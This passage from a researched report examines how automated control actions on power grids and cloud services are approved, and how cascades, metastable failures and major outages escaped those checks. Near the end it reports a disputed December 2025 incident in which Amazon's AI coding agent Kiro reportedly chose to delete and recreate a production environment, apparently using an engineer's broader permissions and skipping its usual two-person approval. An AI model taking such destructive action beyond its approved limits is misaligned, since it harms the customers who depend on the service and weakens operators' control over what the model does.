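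The framework distinguishes a stable state, in which the service recovers from any temporary overload by itself, from a vulnerable one, in which it runs normally until a large enough trigger arrives. Charapko (2024) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. It is stable only below 500, a threshold that would result if every client sent each request twice during an overload. At 750, the service has a quarter of its capacity free and looks healthy. But once it fails, it cannot recover at its normal load, and operators have to turn away at least a third of its usual traffic to restart it.

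This matters for approval because a service costs less to run in the vulnerable state. An action that moved traffic from a second site, raising this service's load from 450 to 750 requests per second, would improve its utilization and pass any check of present capacity. It would also remove the service's ability to recover by itself. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case. A database can answer 300 requests per second alone, or 3,000 with a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90 percent of requests. If the cache fails at that higher load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

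Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable or plausibly metastable failures, then added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration changes, helped trigger about 45 percent, and a similar share had more than one trigger. In more than 55 percent, operators had to reduce the load directly to recover. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. The public reports mostly cover severe incidents, so the survey does not measure how often milder cases occur.

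Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the failure to how components are combined. The server works through its queue, and the clients retry their requests until they get an answer. Each behavior alone is stabilizing, but together they keep the overload going. This suggests better remedies than turning customers away. Clients can wait longer before each successive retry, or the server can answer new requests before retries. In the simulated case, the second remedy works because 30 new requests arrive per step and the server can handle 35. New requests are answered promptly, so clients don't need to retry them, and the spare capacity clears the backlog.

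They also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. A monitor that checked only for overload could miss this kind of failure.

For simple services, engineers can calculate the danger of metastable failure in advance. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) analyzes retry storms in terms of queue sizes, arrival rates, service rates and retry policies. Haeberlen's *Modeling Metastability* (2025) offers a simple model that predicts whether a system has metastable states. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues combine queueing models with simulators and service emulators to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. A reviewer could use such a model to compare the load that would result from an action with the load from which the service can still recover.

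### How many failures follow from one

A branching model describes a cascade with a single number, the propagation rate $r$, which is the average number of further failures that one failure causes directly. One initial failure causes $r$ failures on average, those cause $r^2$ more, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the cascade dies out and the average total, including the initial failure, is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

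The total is 2 at $r = 0.5$, 5 at $r = 0.8$ and 10 at $r = 0.9$. At $r = 1$ the formula gives no finite total, and above 1 a cascade may grow until no components are left to fail.

Suppose a new automatic system prevents 20 percent of initial failures by relieving overloads early. To do this, it runs the other lines closer to their limits, which raises $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Per year | Before | After |
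|---|---|---|
| Initial failures | 100 | 80 |
| Average total per initial failure | 5 | 10 |
| Expected total failures | 500 | 800 |
| Cascades of fewer than 10 failures | 88 | 65 |
| Cascades of 100 failures or more | 0.14 | 1.4 |

Expected failures rise by 60 percent. Even a small increase in propagation, to the break-even value of $r = 0.84$, would cancel the benefit of preventing one initial failure in five.

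The last two rows need an extra assumption, that the number of failures each one directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The probability of a total of $n$ failures is then

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-rn}(rn)^{n-1}}{n!}$$

Small cascades become about a quarter less frequent, but cascades of 100 or more failures increase from one every seven years to more than one a year. An operator who tested the system for six months would probably see fewer incidents and consider it a success.

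The value of $r$ depends on loading, which is the main reason to expect an action to change it. The 2007 overview by Dobson and colleagues includes a model of 1,000 components with random loads, in which each failure adds a small fixed load to all the others. At an average load of 60 percent of the limit, $r$ is about 0.5 and very large cascades hardly ever occur. At 80 percent, $r$ reaches 1. At 90 percent, a small initial disturbance has an 80 percent chance of causing all 1,000 components to fail.

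Researchers have compared the branching model with utility records several times. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, estimated propagation from nine years of outages on a grid of about 200 lines and used the estimate to predict how the total number of outages varies. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, found that the model was consistent with the observed totals. Dobson (2012), in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data*, used the model to predict total outages from a given number of initial outages. These studies tested the model on line outages, many of which do not interrupt any customer's supply.

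A single value of $r$ seems too simple for the 14 years of records. Of the 10,942 outages, at least 6,687 were initial ones, so the average propagation rate was at most 0.39. But the counts of generations imply that only 16 percent of first generations led to another, compared with 55 percent of later ones. Cascades that continue past the first generation may weaken the grid as they spread, or they may start in storms and at times of heavy load. Either way, a reviewer who relied on the long-run average would underestimate the danger during the hours when most cascades spread.

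### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones more frequent

In the invented case, the system's operation raised $r$ immediately. Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues found a slower effect in simulations of how a grid develops over many years. Their OPA model first takes random lines out of service. It then adjusts generation to keep customers supplied, and any line that overloads during this adjustment fails with a set probability. The model repeats the adjustment until no more lines fail.

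After each round, demand rises slightly. If there was a blackout, the model slightly raises the limits of the lines involved, as though engineers had upgraded them. It also adds generation when the reserve gets too small. Growing demand uses up spare capacity and upgrades restore it, until the average line loading settles at around 70 percent. The simulated blackouts then vary in size much as North American ones did.

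The team then tested a protective measure on a standard 118-bus test grid. Whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, the model prevented those lines from failing. Small cascades became less frequent, as intended, but after the grid had settled into a new balance, large ones were more frequent than before.

The probable explanation is that small blackouts prompted upgrades, so fewer small blackouts meant fewer upgrades. Growing demand then used up spare capacity, leaving the grid less able to absorb a cascade that got past ten lines. Dobson and colleagues compare this to forests where firefighters put out every small fire, letting brush build up that can fuel a huge one.

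Dobson and colleagues describe the measure as more effective operation to resolve overloads. The AI switching tools that grid companies are now evaluating have the same purpose, so the result is a reason to ask what happens to the capacity they free. The result applies fully only if demand keeps growing and utilities upgrade lines mainly after blackouts. Engineers also respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, although less intensely, according to Dobson and colleagues. The effect would be weaker if a utility planned its upgrades from measured margins.

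The model also simplifies the physics by keeping the grid's layout fixed, calculating power flow with a linear approximation, and leaving out voltage problems and the timing of events.

Evidence for the long-run mechanism is indirect. Blackout records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China all contain far more large blackouts than independent failures would produce. The OPA model reproduces this pattern, but so does a rival theory, discussed by Dobson and colleagues, in which engineers place limited protective resources as well as they can. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes an analysis by Hines and colleagues finding that large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. That finding is consistent with the OPA model and with many other explanations.

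The tests against line outage records cover failures that spread over minutes or hours, so they cannot answer a question about decades of investment. In 2007, Dobson and colleagues called it an open question how close real grids are to the balance assumed in the model.

### More AI-enabled operators on one grid

The OPA model adjusts all generation together, as though one operator controlled it. On a real grid, many companies act separately, and AI may connect their mistakes in new ways. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue that shared models, common data and synchronized automation could carry a failure along paths that a map of physical connections would not show. The paper presents a conceptual framework and does not measure how often this happens.

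Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, used a simulation to study part of the problem. The research organization RAND published it as a working paper in January 2025. They adapted a game that Wang and colleagues had published in 2020, in which generators choose how much power to produce and load aggregators choose how much load to take on. The total score is

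$$\phi = \sum_{i \in E} U_i(P_i) - \sum_{i \in G} C_i(P_i) - \lambda\,|M|$$

Here $U_i$ is the benefit to each aggregator in the group $E$, $C_i$ is the cost to each generator in the group $G$, and $P_i$ is the power that each one consumes or produces. $M$ is the mismatch between generation and consumption, including losses. The weight $\lambda$ is large, so an imbalance worsens everyone's score.

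At each step, the model cuts some operators off from communication at random and selects one operator to act. If that operator is still connected, it picks an action $a$ with a probability that depends on its own payoff $u(a)$:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{T u(a')}}$$

An operator is more likely to choose a better action, especially when $T$ is high, but has some chance of choosing even a very bad one. In this experiment, AI-enabled operators differed from conventional ones only in that they could choose among all possible actions, rather than just those close to their current one.

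Tapia and colleagues gave the wider choice to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type. In two further settings, they gave it only to six generators or only to six aggregators. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time. The best possible score was near zero. With one AI-enabled operator of each type, the average score rose slowly to about −15,000. With three of each, it rose faster but ended lower, at about −16,000.

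At higher adoption it rose even faster, but more and more runs then fell toward a much worse equilibrium at about −4.5 million. The paper is unclear about the adoption level at which instability begins, since one passage seems to count six of each type as stable and another as unstable.

Giving AI-enabled operators a wide choice of actions did harm because it made their rare mistakes large. A conventional operator's bad action made only a small change, so the next operator could easily compensate. An AI-enabled generator, however, could swing its output across its whole range. The next operator to act might be the wrong type to correct this, might be at its own limit, or might make another mistake. When few operators were AI-enabled, the conventional majority could compensate for such mistakes.

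In the baseline simulations, no run that reached the bad equilibrium ever left it, so the risk also grows with time. Suppose each wide choice has a 1-in-10,000 chance of sending the system there. If AI-enabled operators make 100 of the 1,000 moves, about 1 percent of runs end in the bad equilibrium. If they make all 1,000, the share rises to 9.5 percent, and over 10,000 moves it would reach 63 percent. A low adoption level that looks safe over 1,000 steps might therefore look worse in a longer test. Tapia and colleagues call for longer runs.

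They also tried restricting AI-enabled operators to actions near their current one, a limit that a reviewer could impose as a condition of approval. The score then rose to a stable level of about −970,000, which is far better than −4.5 million but about 60 times further from zero than the results with one or three unrestricted AI-enabled operators of each type. If unrestricted runs end at either −15,000 or −4.5 million, the restriction improves the average only when more than about 21 percent of them would end at −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues plot the runs but do not count how many ended there. They suggest that a wider but still limited range of actions might lower the score less.

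The team separately tested three other advantages: more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures and a higher chance of picking the best available action. None caused the same drift. In this model, then, the size of each move was more dangerous than its speed.

The baseline is somewhat uncertain because Tapia and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the results of Wang and colleagues. Both versions had a stable equilibrium far below zero, but Tapia and colleagues also found a better outcome near zero that the original did not report. They did not have the original code, and their starting conditions or parameters may have differed. The bad equilibrium may be the game's natural result when every operator pursues its own payoff, or it may come from Tapia and colleagues' implementation. They describe their conclusions as suggestive and limited to this algorithm.

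Their recommendations include limiting the actions of AI systems, using the systems in less critical positions and having humans oversee them. The simulation most directly supports limiting actions, since it has no human reviewer. It also has no power lines that can overload, so it cannot show whether one of these large swings would start a physical cascade.

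## What do major outages show about how actions were approved?

Unlike the moves in that simulation, most real control actions are checked in some way first, and after a large outage the operator or outside investigators often publish what the check covered. AI played no part in the best-documented cases: the European grid split of 2006, the Iberian blackout of 2025, and large outages at Facebook in 2021 and at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2017 and October 2025. People or conventional programs chose and checked the actions in those cases. An AI agent reportedly made the harmful change in a much smaller AWS interruption in December 2025.

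### An approval for a different hour

On the evening of November 4, 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off both circuits of its Conneforde–Diele power line so that a cruise ship could travel down the River Ems to the sea. E.ON had done this several times before. About half an hour later, the continental European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

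The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, traces the approval to a plan to take a line out of service at 1 a.m. on November 5. E.ON found no problem in its N-1 study for that hour. The neighboring operators, RWE and TenneT, found in their own studies that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. E.ON and TenneT also agreed to offer 350 MW less capacity for cross-border trade while the line was out.

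On November 3, the shipyard asked E.ON to switch the line off three hours earlier, at 10 p.m. on November 4. E.ON analyzed its own grid again, found no problem and provisionally agreed. But it did not tell its neighbors until 7 p.m. on November 4, and it left the outage out of the forecast data it sent to all the other operators. The request had also come too late for a similar cut in trade, because market rules had already fixed the capacity for that evening. More power would therefore flow across the border at 10 p.m. than the neighbors had assumed in their studies.

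At about 9:30 p.m., RWE ran a new N-1 calculation for its own grid, and both neighbors consented. E.ON calculated the present flows, which were within their limits. Its staff then assumed, without calculating, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion once the line was off, although the company's rules required them to check. UCTE found that the grid did not meet the criterion with the line off.

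The Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line, which connected the two companies' grids, was the weak point. Protection equipment at E.ON's end would disconnect the line at 3,000 amperes, but RWE's equipment at the other end would do so at 2,100. E.ON's dispatchers did not know about the lower setting. RWE says it had sent E.ON the figure in 2003 and mentioned the settings again by telephone that evening.

Soon after 10 p.m., the current on this line passed RWE's warning level of 1,795 amperes, and RWE asked E.ON to act urgently. E.ON's dispatchers estimated that joining two busbars (the conductors that connect lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen would lower the current by about 80 amperes. They joined them two minutes later, without doing a calculation or consulting RWE. The investigators' simulations showed that this raised the current by 67 amperes. The line disconnected within about two seconds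 of the busbars being joined, and the grid had split 15 seconds later.

The estimate was wrong by 147 amperes, or 7 percent of the current at which RWE's equipment acted. On a lightly loaded line, the mistake might have gone unnoticed. E.ON could have relieved the line earlier through redispatch, as it had in similar situations, but saw no immediate need until 10:07 p.m., when it was too late. Under German rules, dispatchers also had to try free measures, such as switching, before paying generators to change their output.

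UCTE recommended that operators run N-1 simulations regularly during operation, include failures in neighboring grids, and test their remedial actions numerically in advance. Such preparation would have helped on November 4, because two minutes was enough time to look up an earlier result but not to run a new study.

### A check that expired while a program was working

A similar gap between a check and the action it covered caused the AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, although this time a program did both. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services need. Customers' computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two programs that keep these addresses up to date. The Planner regularly writes a new plan for which machines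 should receive traffic. Three copies of the Enactor put the latest plan into effect, working independently so that a fault in one does not stop the others.

Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of services, normally quickly. On October 19, one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table shows what happened next, using invented plan numbers.

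| Step | What happened | Plan in force for DynamoDB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A confirms that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, then gets delayed | 9 |
| 2 | Enactor B confirms that plan 30 is newer and applies it | 30 |
| 3 | B starts to delete plans much older than 30, while A finally applies plan 10 | 10 |
| 4 | B deletes plan 10 because of its age | None |

DynamoDB's main address record for the Northern Virginia region was now empty. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply a new one, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

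A's check was correct at the time but out of date when A acted on it. The Enactors already wrote each update as a single transaction, so comparing the plans' ages within that transaction would probably have prevented this. The cleanup program also needed to check whether a plan was in use, because it evidently judged plans by their age and could delete an active one.

AWS restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but new virtual servers still could not start. The system that manages the physical machines had to re-register so many of them that the registrations timed out before it could finish. This was an example of the metastable failures described earlier. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the system.

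Another automatic control then made things worse. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, run health checks and remove any server that fails. Some new servers failed these checks because their network settings had not yet arrived, and the load balancers removed healthy capacity. Removing a failed server is a sensible action to approve in advance, but the approval depended on the health checks being right. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 a.m. The whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after it began.

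AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### How damping the Iberian oscillations raised the voltage

In both cases, a fresh calculation or comparison would have exposed the mistake. The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 is harder to judge, because the operators' actions achieved their purpose. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m., and more than 50 million people lost power. The outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. The Expert Panel, with members from grid operators, regional coordination centers and regulators, published its final report in March 2026.

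Two oscillations preceded the collapse, according to the summary in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). The first, at 0.63 hertz, lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and was mainly within the peninsula. The panel traced it to converters (the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid) in one area of southern Spain. *Iberian blackout*, by the Imperial College London engineer Janusz Bialek, attributes it to faulty controls at a single solar plant. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar inter-area oscillation at about 0.2 hertz, in which Iberia swung against eastern Europe.

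Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for such events. They reduced Spain's exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain, ten of them at 400 kilovolts (kV) by Bialek's count. Spanish operators also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations. The oscillations died down, but all three measures tended to raise the voltage.

Disconnecting a reactor raises the voltage because the reactor was holding it down. Connecting parallel lines and cutting exports raise it by leaving the lines with surplus reactive power. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which stays nearly constant, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 100 Mvar and absorbs 100. If operators connect an identical line beside it, each line carries half the current, so each still produces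 100 Mvar but absorbs only 25. The pair then has a surplus of 150 Mvar, which pushes the voltage up. If operators instead halve the current on the single line by cutting exports, the surplus is 75 Mvar.

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kV, so both of the quantities the operators had been trying to correct looked acceptable. But they had few ways to stop another voltage rise quickly. About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, according to the Expert Panel, and operators had to connect the rest by hand. Only ten conventional power plants were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where much of the solar power was.

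That shortage began with the previous day's planning. One generator was reported unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. According to EPRI, the number of scheduled plants that could control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Anyone approving individual switching actions on April 28 would have been working with a grid that already had few reserves because of the generating schedule approved earlier.

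It is unclear how thoroughly the control room checked each action in advance. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, mostly on reactors and lines. The reports it reviewed, the latest from October 2025, did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish operator had or how well they worked.

### From the first disconnection to collapse

The final rise in voltage began at 12:32:00. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, most of them absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced. For example, a plant that absorbed 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants also reduced output or disconnected, for reasons that investigators could not establish, and some rooftop solar panels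 switched off automatically because of the high voltage.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants behind two substations near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several other regions disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
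| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the plants still connected. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

A reviewer who relied on the official voltage limit would have had little warning and would have approved a state in which plants were already disconnecting. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some could disconnect as soon as the voltage rose above the permitted range. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would let a brief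 spike pass. Bialek notes that the transmission voltage was still below 435 kV when the transformer near Granada disconnected.

### Why load shedding did not stop it

Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers when generation falls short, kept the western part of the European grid from collapsing in 2006. That area had lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and many small generators then disconnected as the frequency fell to about 49 hertz. Automatic schemes and operators cut off around 17,000 MW of demand, and the frequency recovered. Operators reconnected the three parts of the split grid within 38 minutes.

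In Iberia the frequency also fell, because so many plants had disconnected, and load shedding started as designed. But high voltage was causing the plants to disconnect. Customers' equipment and the loaded lines that supply it absorb reactive power. Bialek concludes that cutting customers off raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. EPRI says more generally that load-shedding schemes can worsen overvoltage. They may also cut off rooftop solar panels along with the customers, which removes generation that the grid needs.

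The Expert Panel confirmed that the load-shedding schemes met their requirements, and recommended redesigning them to handle fast changes in voltage. Load shedding is a control action that engineers approve in advance, and they had approved it for a shortage of power. On April 28 it responded to a falling frequency that had a different cause.

The panel also simulated the outage with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. In those simulations, Iberia still fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

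### What mattered most in Iberia

Investigators broadly agree on the sequence of events but differ over how much each cause mattered. The panel found that several factors interacted to cause the collapse and that none would have caused it alone. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control in Spain. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which supports this conclusion. On this view, the measures against the oscillations helped create the conditions for the blackout but did not directly cause it.

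Bialek gives those measures more weight. He names "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage control as a direct cause, alongside Spain's inadequate arrangements for controlling voltage. He also says the rise in voltage was not unexpected. If so, the operators may have known each measure's side effect but lacked a fast way to offset it.

EPRI gives no opinion on causation, but many of its observations concern the grid operator's choices. The oscillations kept returning, which suggested to EPRI that the operator had treated the symptoms rather than the cause. EPRI considers reconnecting lines generally less effective against inter-area oscillations than starting generators with suitable stabilizing controls, and it asks why the operator did not use hydroelectric plants. Iberdrola and Endesa, the two utilities that paid for EPRI's review, run power plants. The panel found that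 several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75 percent of the time, and that Spanish rules imposed no economic penalty for this.

The panel also has ties to the parties. Experts from Austrian and Hungarian operators led it, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists staff of the Spanish, Portuguese and French operators among its members. Spain's regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against both the Spanish grid operator and power companies, so legal responsibility was still undecided.

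A more political dispute concerns renewable energy. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. Strategic Energy (2025) argued that renewable plants were technically able to control voltage but the rules did not allow it. The panel's findings fit this explanation better than a general case against renewables, although the panel also found faulty protection settings at many plants. The Spanish operator has since begun authorizing renewable plants to control voltage.

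The timing supports the panel's weighting. The voltage had settled after the damping measures, and its last rise began about ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, when renewable plants reduced their output. The measures probably made the collapse easier to start. Ignoring the oscillations would also have been dangerous, so a good review would have compared several ways of damping them by their effect on the voltage reserve. The hydroelectric plants that EPRI mentions might have done well in that comparison, because a conventional generator can damp swings and control voltage at the same time.

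### When a gate fails or does not apply

On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, somebody issued a command to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the network that links the company's data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had an automated audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

A second automatic response made the outage worse. When Facebook's DNS servers could not reach the data centers, they withdrew the announcements that other networks use to find them. The servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could reach them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about seven hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. The outage also locked employees out of their offices, which slowed the repair.

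Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the audit tool, but the company declined to add to its public explanation. The tool may have judged the command safe, never received it, or detected the danger but failed to block it. Each fault would need a different test, so without knowing which occurred, other operators can learn only that an automated check may fail when they depend on it.

An approved procedure can also fail when a person enters a wrong value. In February 2017, AWS staff were investigating a slow billing process in S3, the company's storage service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how an authorized employee followed an established playbook to remove a few servers, but entered one value incorrectly and removed many more. Neither the employee's authorization nor the procedure's approval covered the number of servers in that command.

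The case involving an AI agent is small and disputed. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

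Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It said the interruption occurred because a person misconfigured access, a mistake that could have happened with any tool or manual action. It also said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second incident entirely false.

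The two accounts of the December outage may both be largely right. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, in *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, that by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people. If the agent inherited the engineer's permissions, it could have deleted the environment without the usual approval. Both the agent's choice to delete the environment and the access error that let it proceed would then have contributed to the outage.

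Amazon says it has added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an AI agent. Reviewing access also differs from reviewing each action, because a colleague might reasonably agree that an engineer needs access to repair a service without knowing that an agent will use it to delete the service.

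### The approvals that nobody reports

These cases show some ways an approval can fail, but not how often it does. E.ON had switched off the same line for the same shipyard several times before 2006. Spanish operators carried out dozens of switching actions on the morning of April 28 before the collapse began. AWS's programs maintain hundreds of thousands of address records, and no one noticed the fault in their timing until one Enactor ran unusually late.

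Without data on successful approvals, it is hard to tell whether a practice that appears in outage reports is dangerous or merely common. Suppose that operators make a million switching decisions, that ten lead to an outage, and that eight of those ten relied on an estimate instead of a calculation. The reports on the ten outages would be the same whether operators relied on estimates in 80 percent of all their decisions or in 10 percent. At 80 percent, estimating is no riskier than calculating, because both lead to one outage per 100,000 decisions, but at 10 percent it is 36 times as risky.

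A single case can still support a firm conclusion about a single decision. The investigators' simulation of the 2006 busbar step shows the result E.ON's dispatchers would have got from a calculation. It does not show how many other outages a rule requiring such calculations would prevent, or how many urgent actions the rule would delay.

The public record also leaves out most small failures. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, such as when a large share of a service's infrastructure fails. By Amazon's description, the Cost Explorer interruption was far below that level, and it became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. Blocked actions are also rarely reported, whether the gate stopped a harmful action or blocked a safe one by mistake. Mistaken blocks can leave a line overloaded or a service broken for longer.

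Many of the accounts also come from organizations with a stake in the findings. Facebook and AWS investigated their own outages. UCTE's committee relied on information from the grid operators and did not audit them directly.

There is even less evidence about AI agents. One disputed interruption is not enough to calculate a failure rate for Kiro without a count of the changes it has made safely. Comparing Kiro with human engineers would require the same count for them, on tasks of similar difficulty.

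## What do existing rules require before an automated control may act?

In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers skipped the N-1 calculation that the company's own rules required. The law now requires grid operators in Europe and North America to make such checks, and equipment that acts without human approval must meet further conditions. Rules written for AI are newer and mostly voluntary. The main binding one, the European Union's AI Act, will not impose its strictest duties on infrastructure until December 2027.

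### Automatic schemes in North America

PRC-012-2 is the North American reliability standard for remedial action schemes. NERC writes reliability standards, which bind US grid companies once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. FERC approved PRC-012-2 in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017).

The standard took effect in January 2021. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026) still listed it in August 2026, and none of the revision projects listed there would replace it. Canadian provinces adopt such standards separately. British Columbia did so through BCUC's *Order R-6-25* (2025), and Nova Scotia has enforced the standard since April 2021, according to NSUARB's *NERC Mandatory Standards Subject to Enforcement in NS*.

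NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the approval procedure. Before a scheme goes into service, its owner sends the design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide region. The coordinator normally has four months to review them. If it finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it before switching the scheme on.

NERC chose the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid, including problems in neighboring regions, and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. An owner may want a scheme for economic reasons and overlook a risk it creates for others.

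Much of the review concerns what happens when the scheme goes wrong. Suppose a 900 MW power plant is connected to the grid by two lines that can each carry 500 MW. If either line fails, the scheme disconnects 400 MW of generation to avoid overloading the other.

A faulty relay could trigger this scheme when no line has failed, and the grid would suddenly lose 400 MW. The owner must show that after any such malfunction of a single component, the grid would remain stable, no cascade would start, and equipment and voltages would stay within their limits. The relay could also do nothing when a line fails, leaving 900 MW on a 500 MW line. The owner must show that the grid would still perform as required if any single component of the scheme failed when it was needed.

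Suppose each relay has a 1 percent chance of being stuck off, so that it misses a real line failure, and a 1 percent chance of being stuck on, so that it reports a failure that has not happened. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other.

| Arrangement | Scheme fails to act when needed | Scheme acts when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trigger the scheme | 0.01% | 1.99% |
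| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

These figures assume that the relays fail independently. Three copies of the same AI model would tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so a vote among them would add little reliability.

The coordinator also checks that the scheme does not interact harmfully with other schemes or with protection and control systems. The checklist does not specify how to check this, although separate reviews can easily miss such interactions.

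The coordinator can designate a scheme as "limited impact" if neither its unintended operation nor its failure to operate could contribute to a cascade, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations. The scheme's owner is then exempt from the single-component requirements.

### What happens after approval

PRC-012-2 requires periodic checks after approval. At least every five years, the planning coordinator, which studies the future grid, must confirm that each scheme still solves its original problem, avoids harmful interactions and would be safe if it malfunctioned. According to Coyne, the first evaluation of schemes that existed when the standard took effect was due by January 1, 2026. Owners must also test each scheme in practice every six years, or every twelve if it has limited impact.

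Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, the owner normally has 120 days to help analyze the event. The analysis covers whether the right conditions triggered the scheme and whether it responded as designed, solved the problem and had harmful side effects. Side effects matter because a scheme can work as designed and still do harm, as load shedding apparently did in Iberia. If the analysis finds a deficiency, the owner has six months to submit a plan for correcting it.

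A new review is necessary if the owner changes the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, or its logic (except to correct an error). NERC gives the example of a scheme that reduces a plant's output when one of its two lines fails. If a new connection turns the two lines into three, the scheme must monitor all three, and the owner must seek approval again.

Changing only a threshold does not require a new review. For example, an owner could raise the current at which a scheme starts disconnecting customers from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes. This exemption seems generous, since a single current setting that E.ON's dispatchers did not know about played a large part in the 2006 grid split. A change elsewhere in the grid does not trigger a new review either, unless it requires a change to the scheme. Any problem caused by such a change could therefore go unexamined until the next five-year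 evaluation.

The standard does not mention AI, and it would be hard to apply to some AI systems. Retraining a controller would probably count as changing its logic, so each new version might need a review lasting up to four months. A controller that kept learning while in service could hardly comply. An AI agent that chose its own actions from minute to minute might not count as a remedial action scheme, because the definition FERC uses covers responses to predetermined conditions. Such an agent could then face less review under this standard than a controller with less freedom.

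NERC's binding cybersecurity standards cover the systems that monitor and control the grid, but most of them predate generative AI and do not address whether operators may use it, according to a post on Energy Central.

### Europe's rules for grid operators

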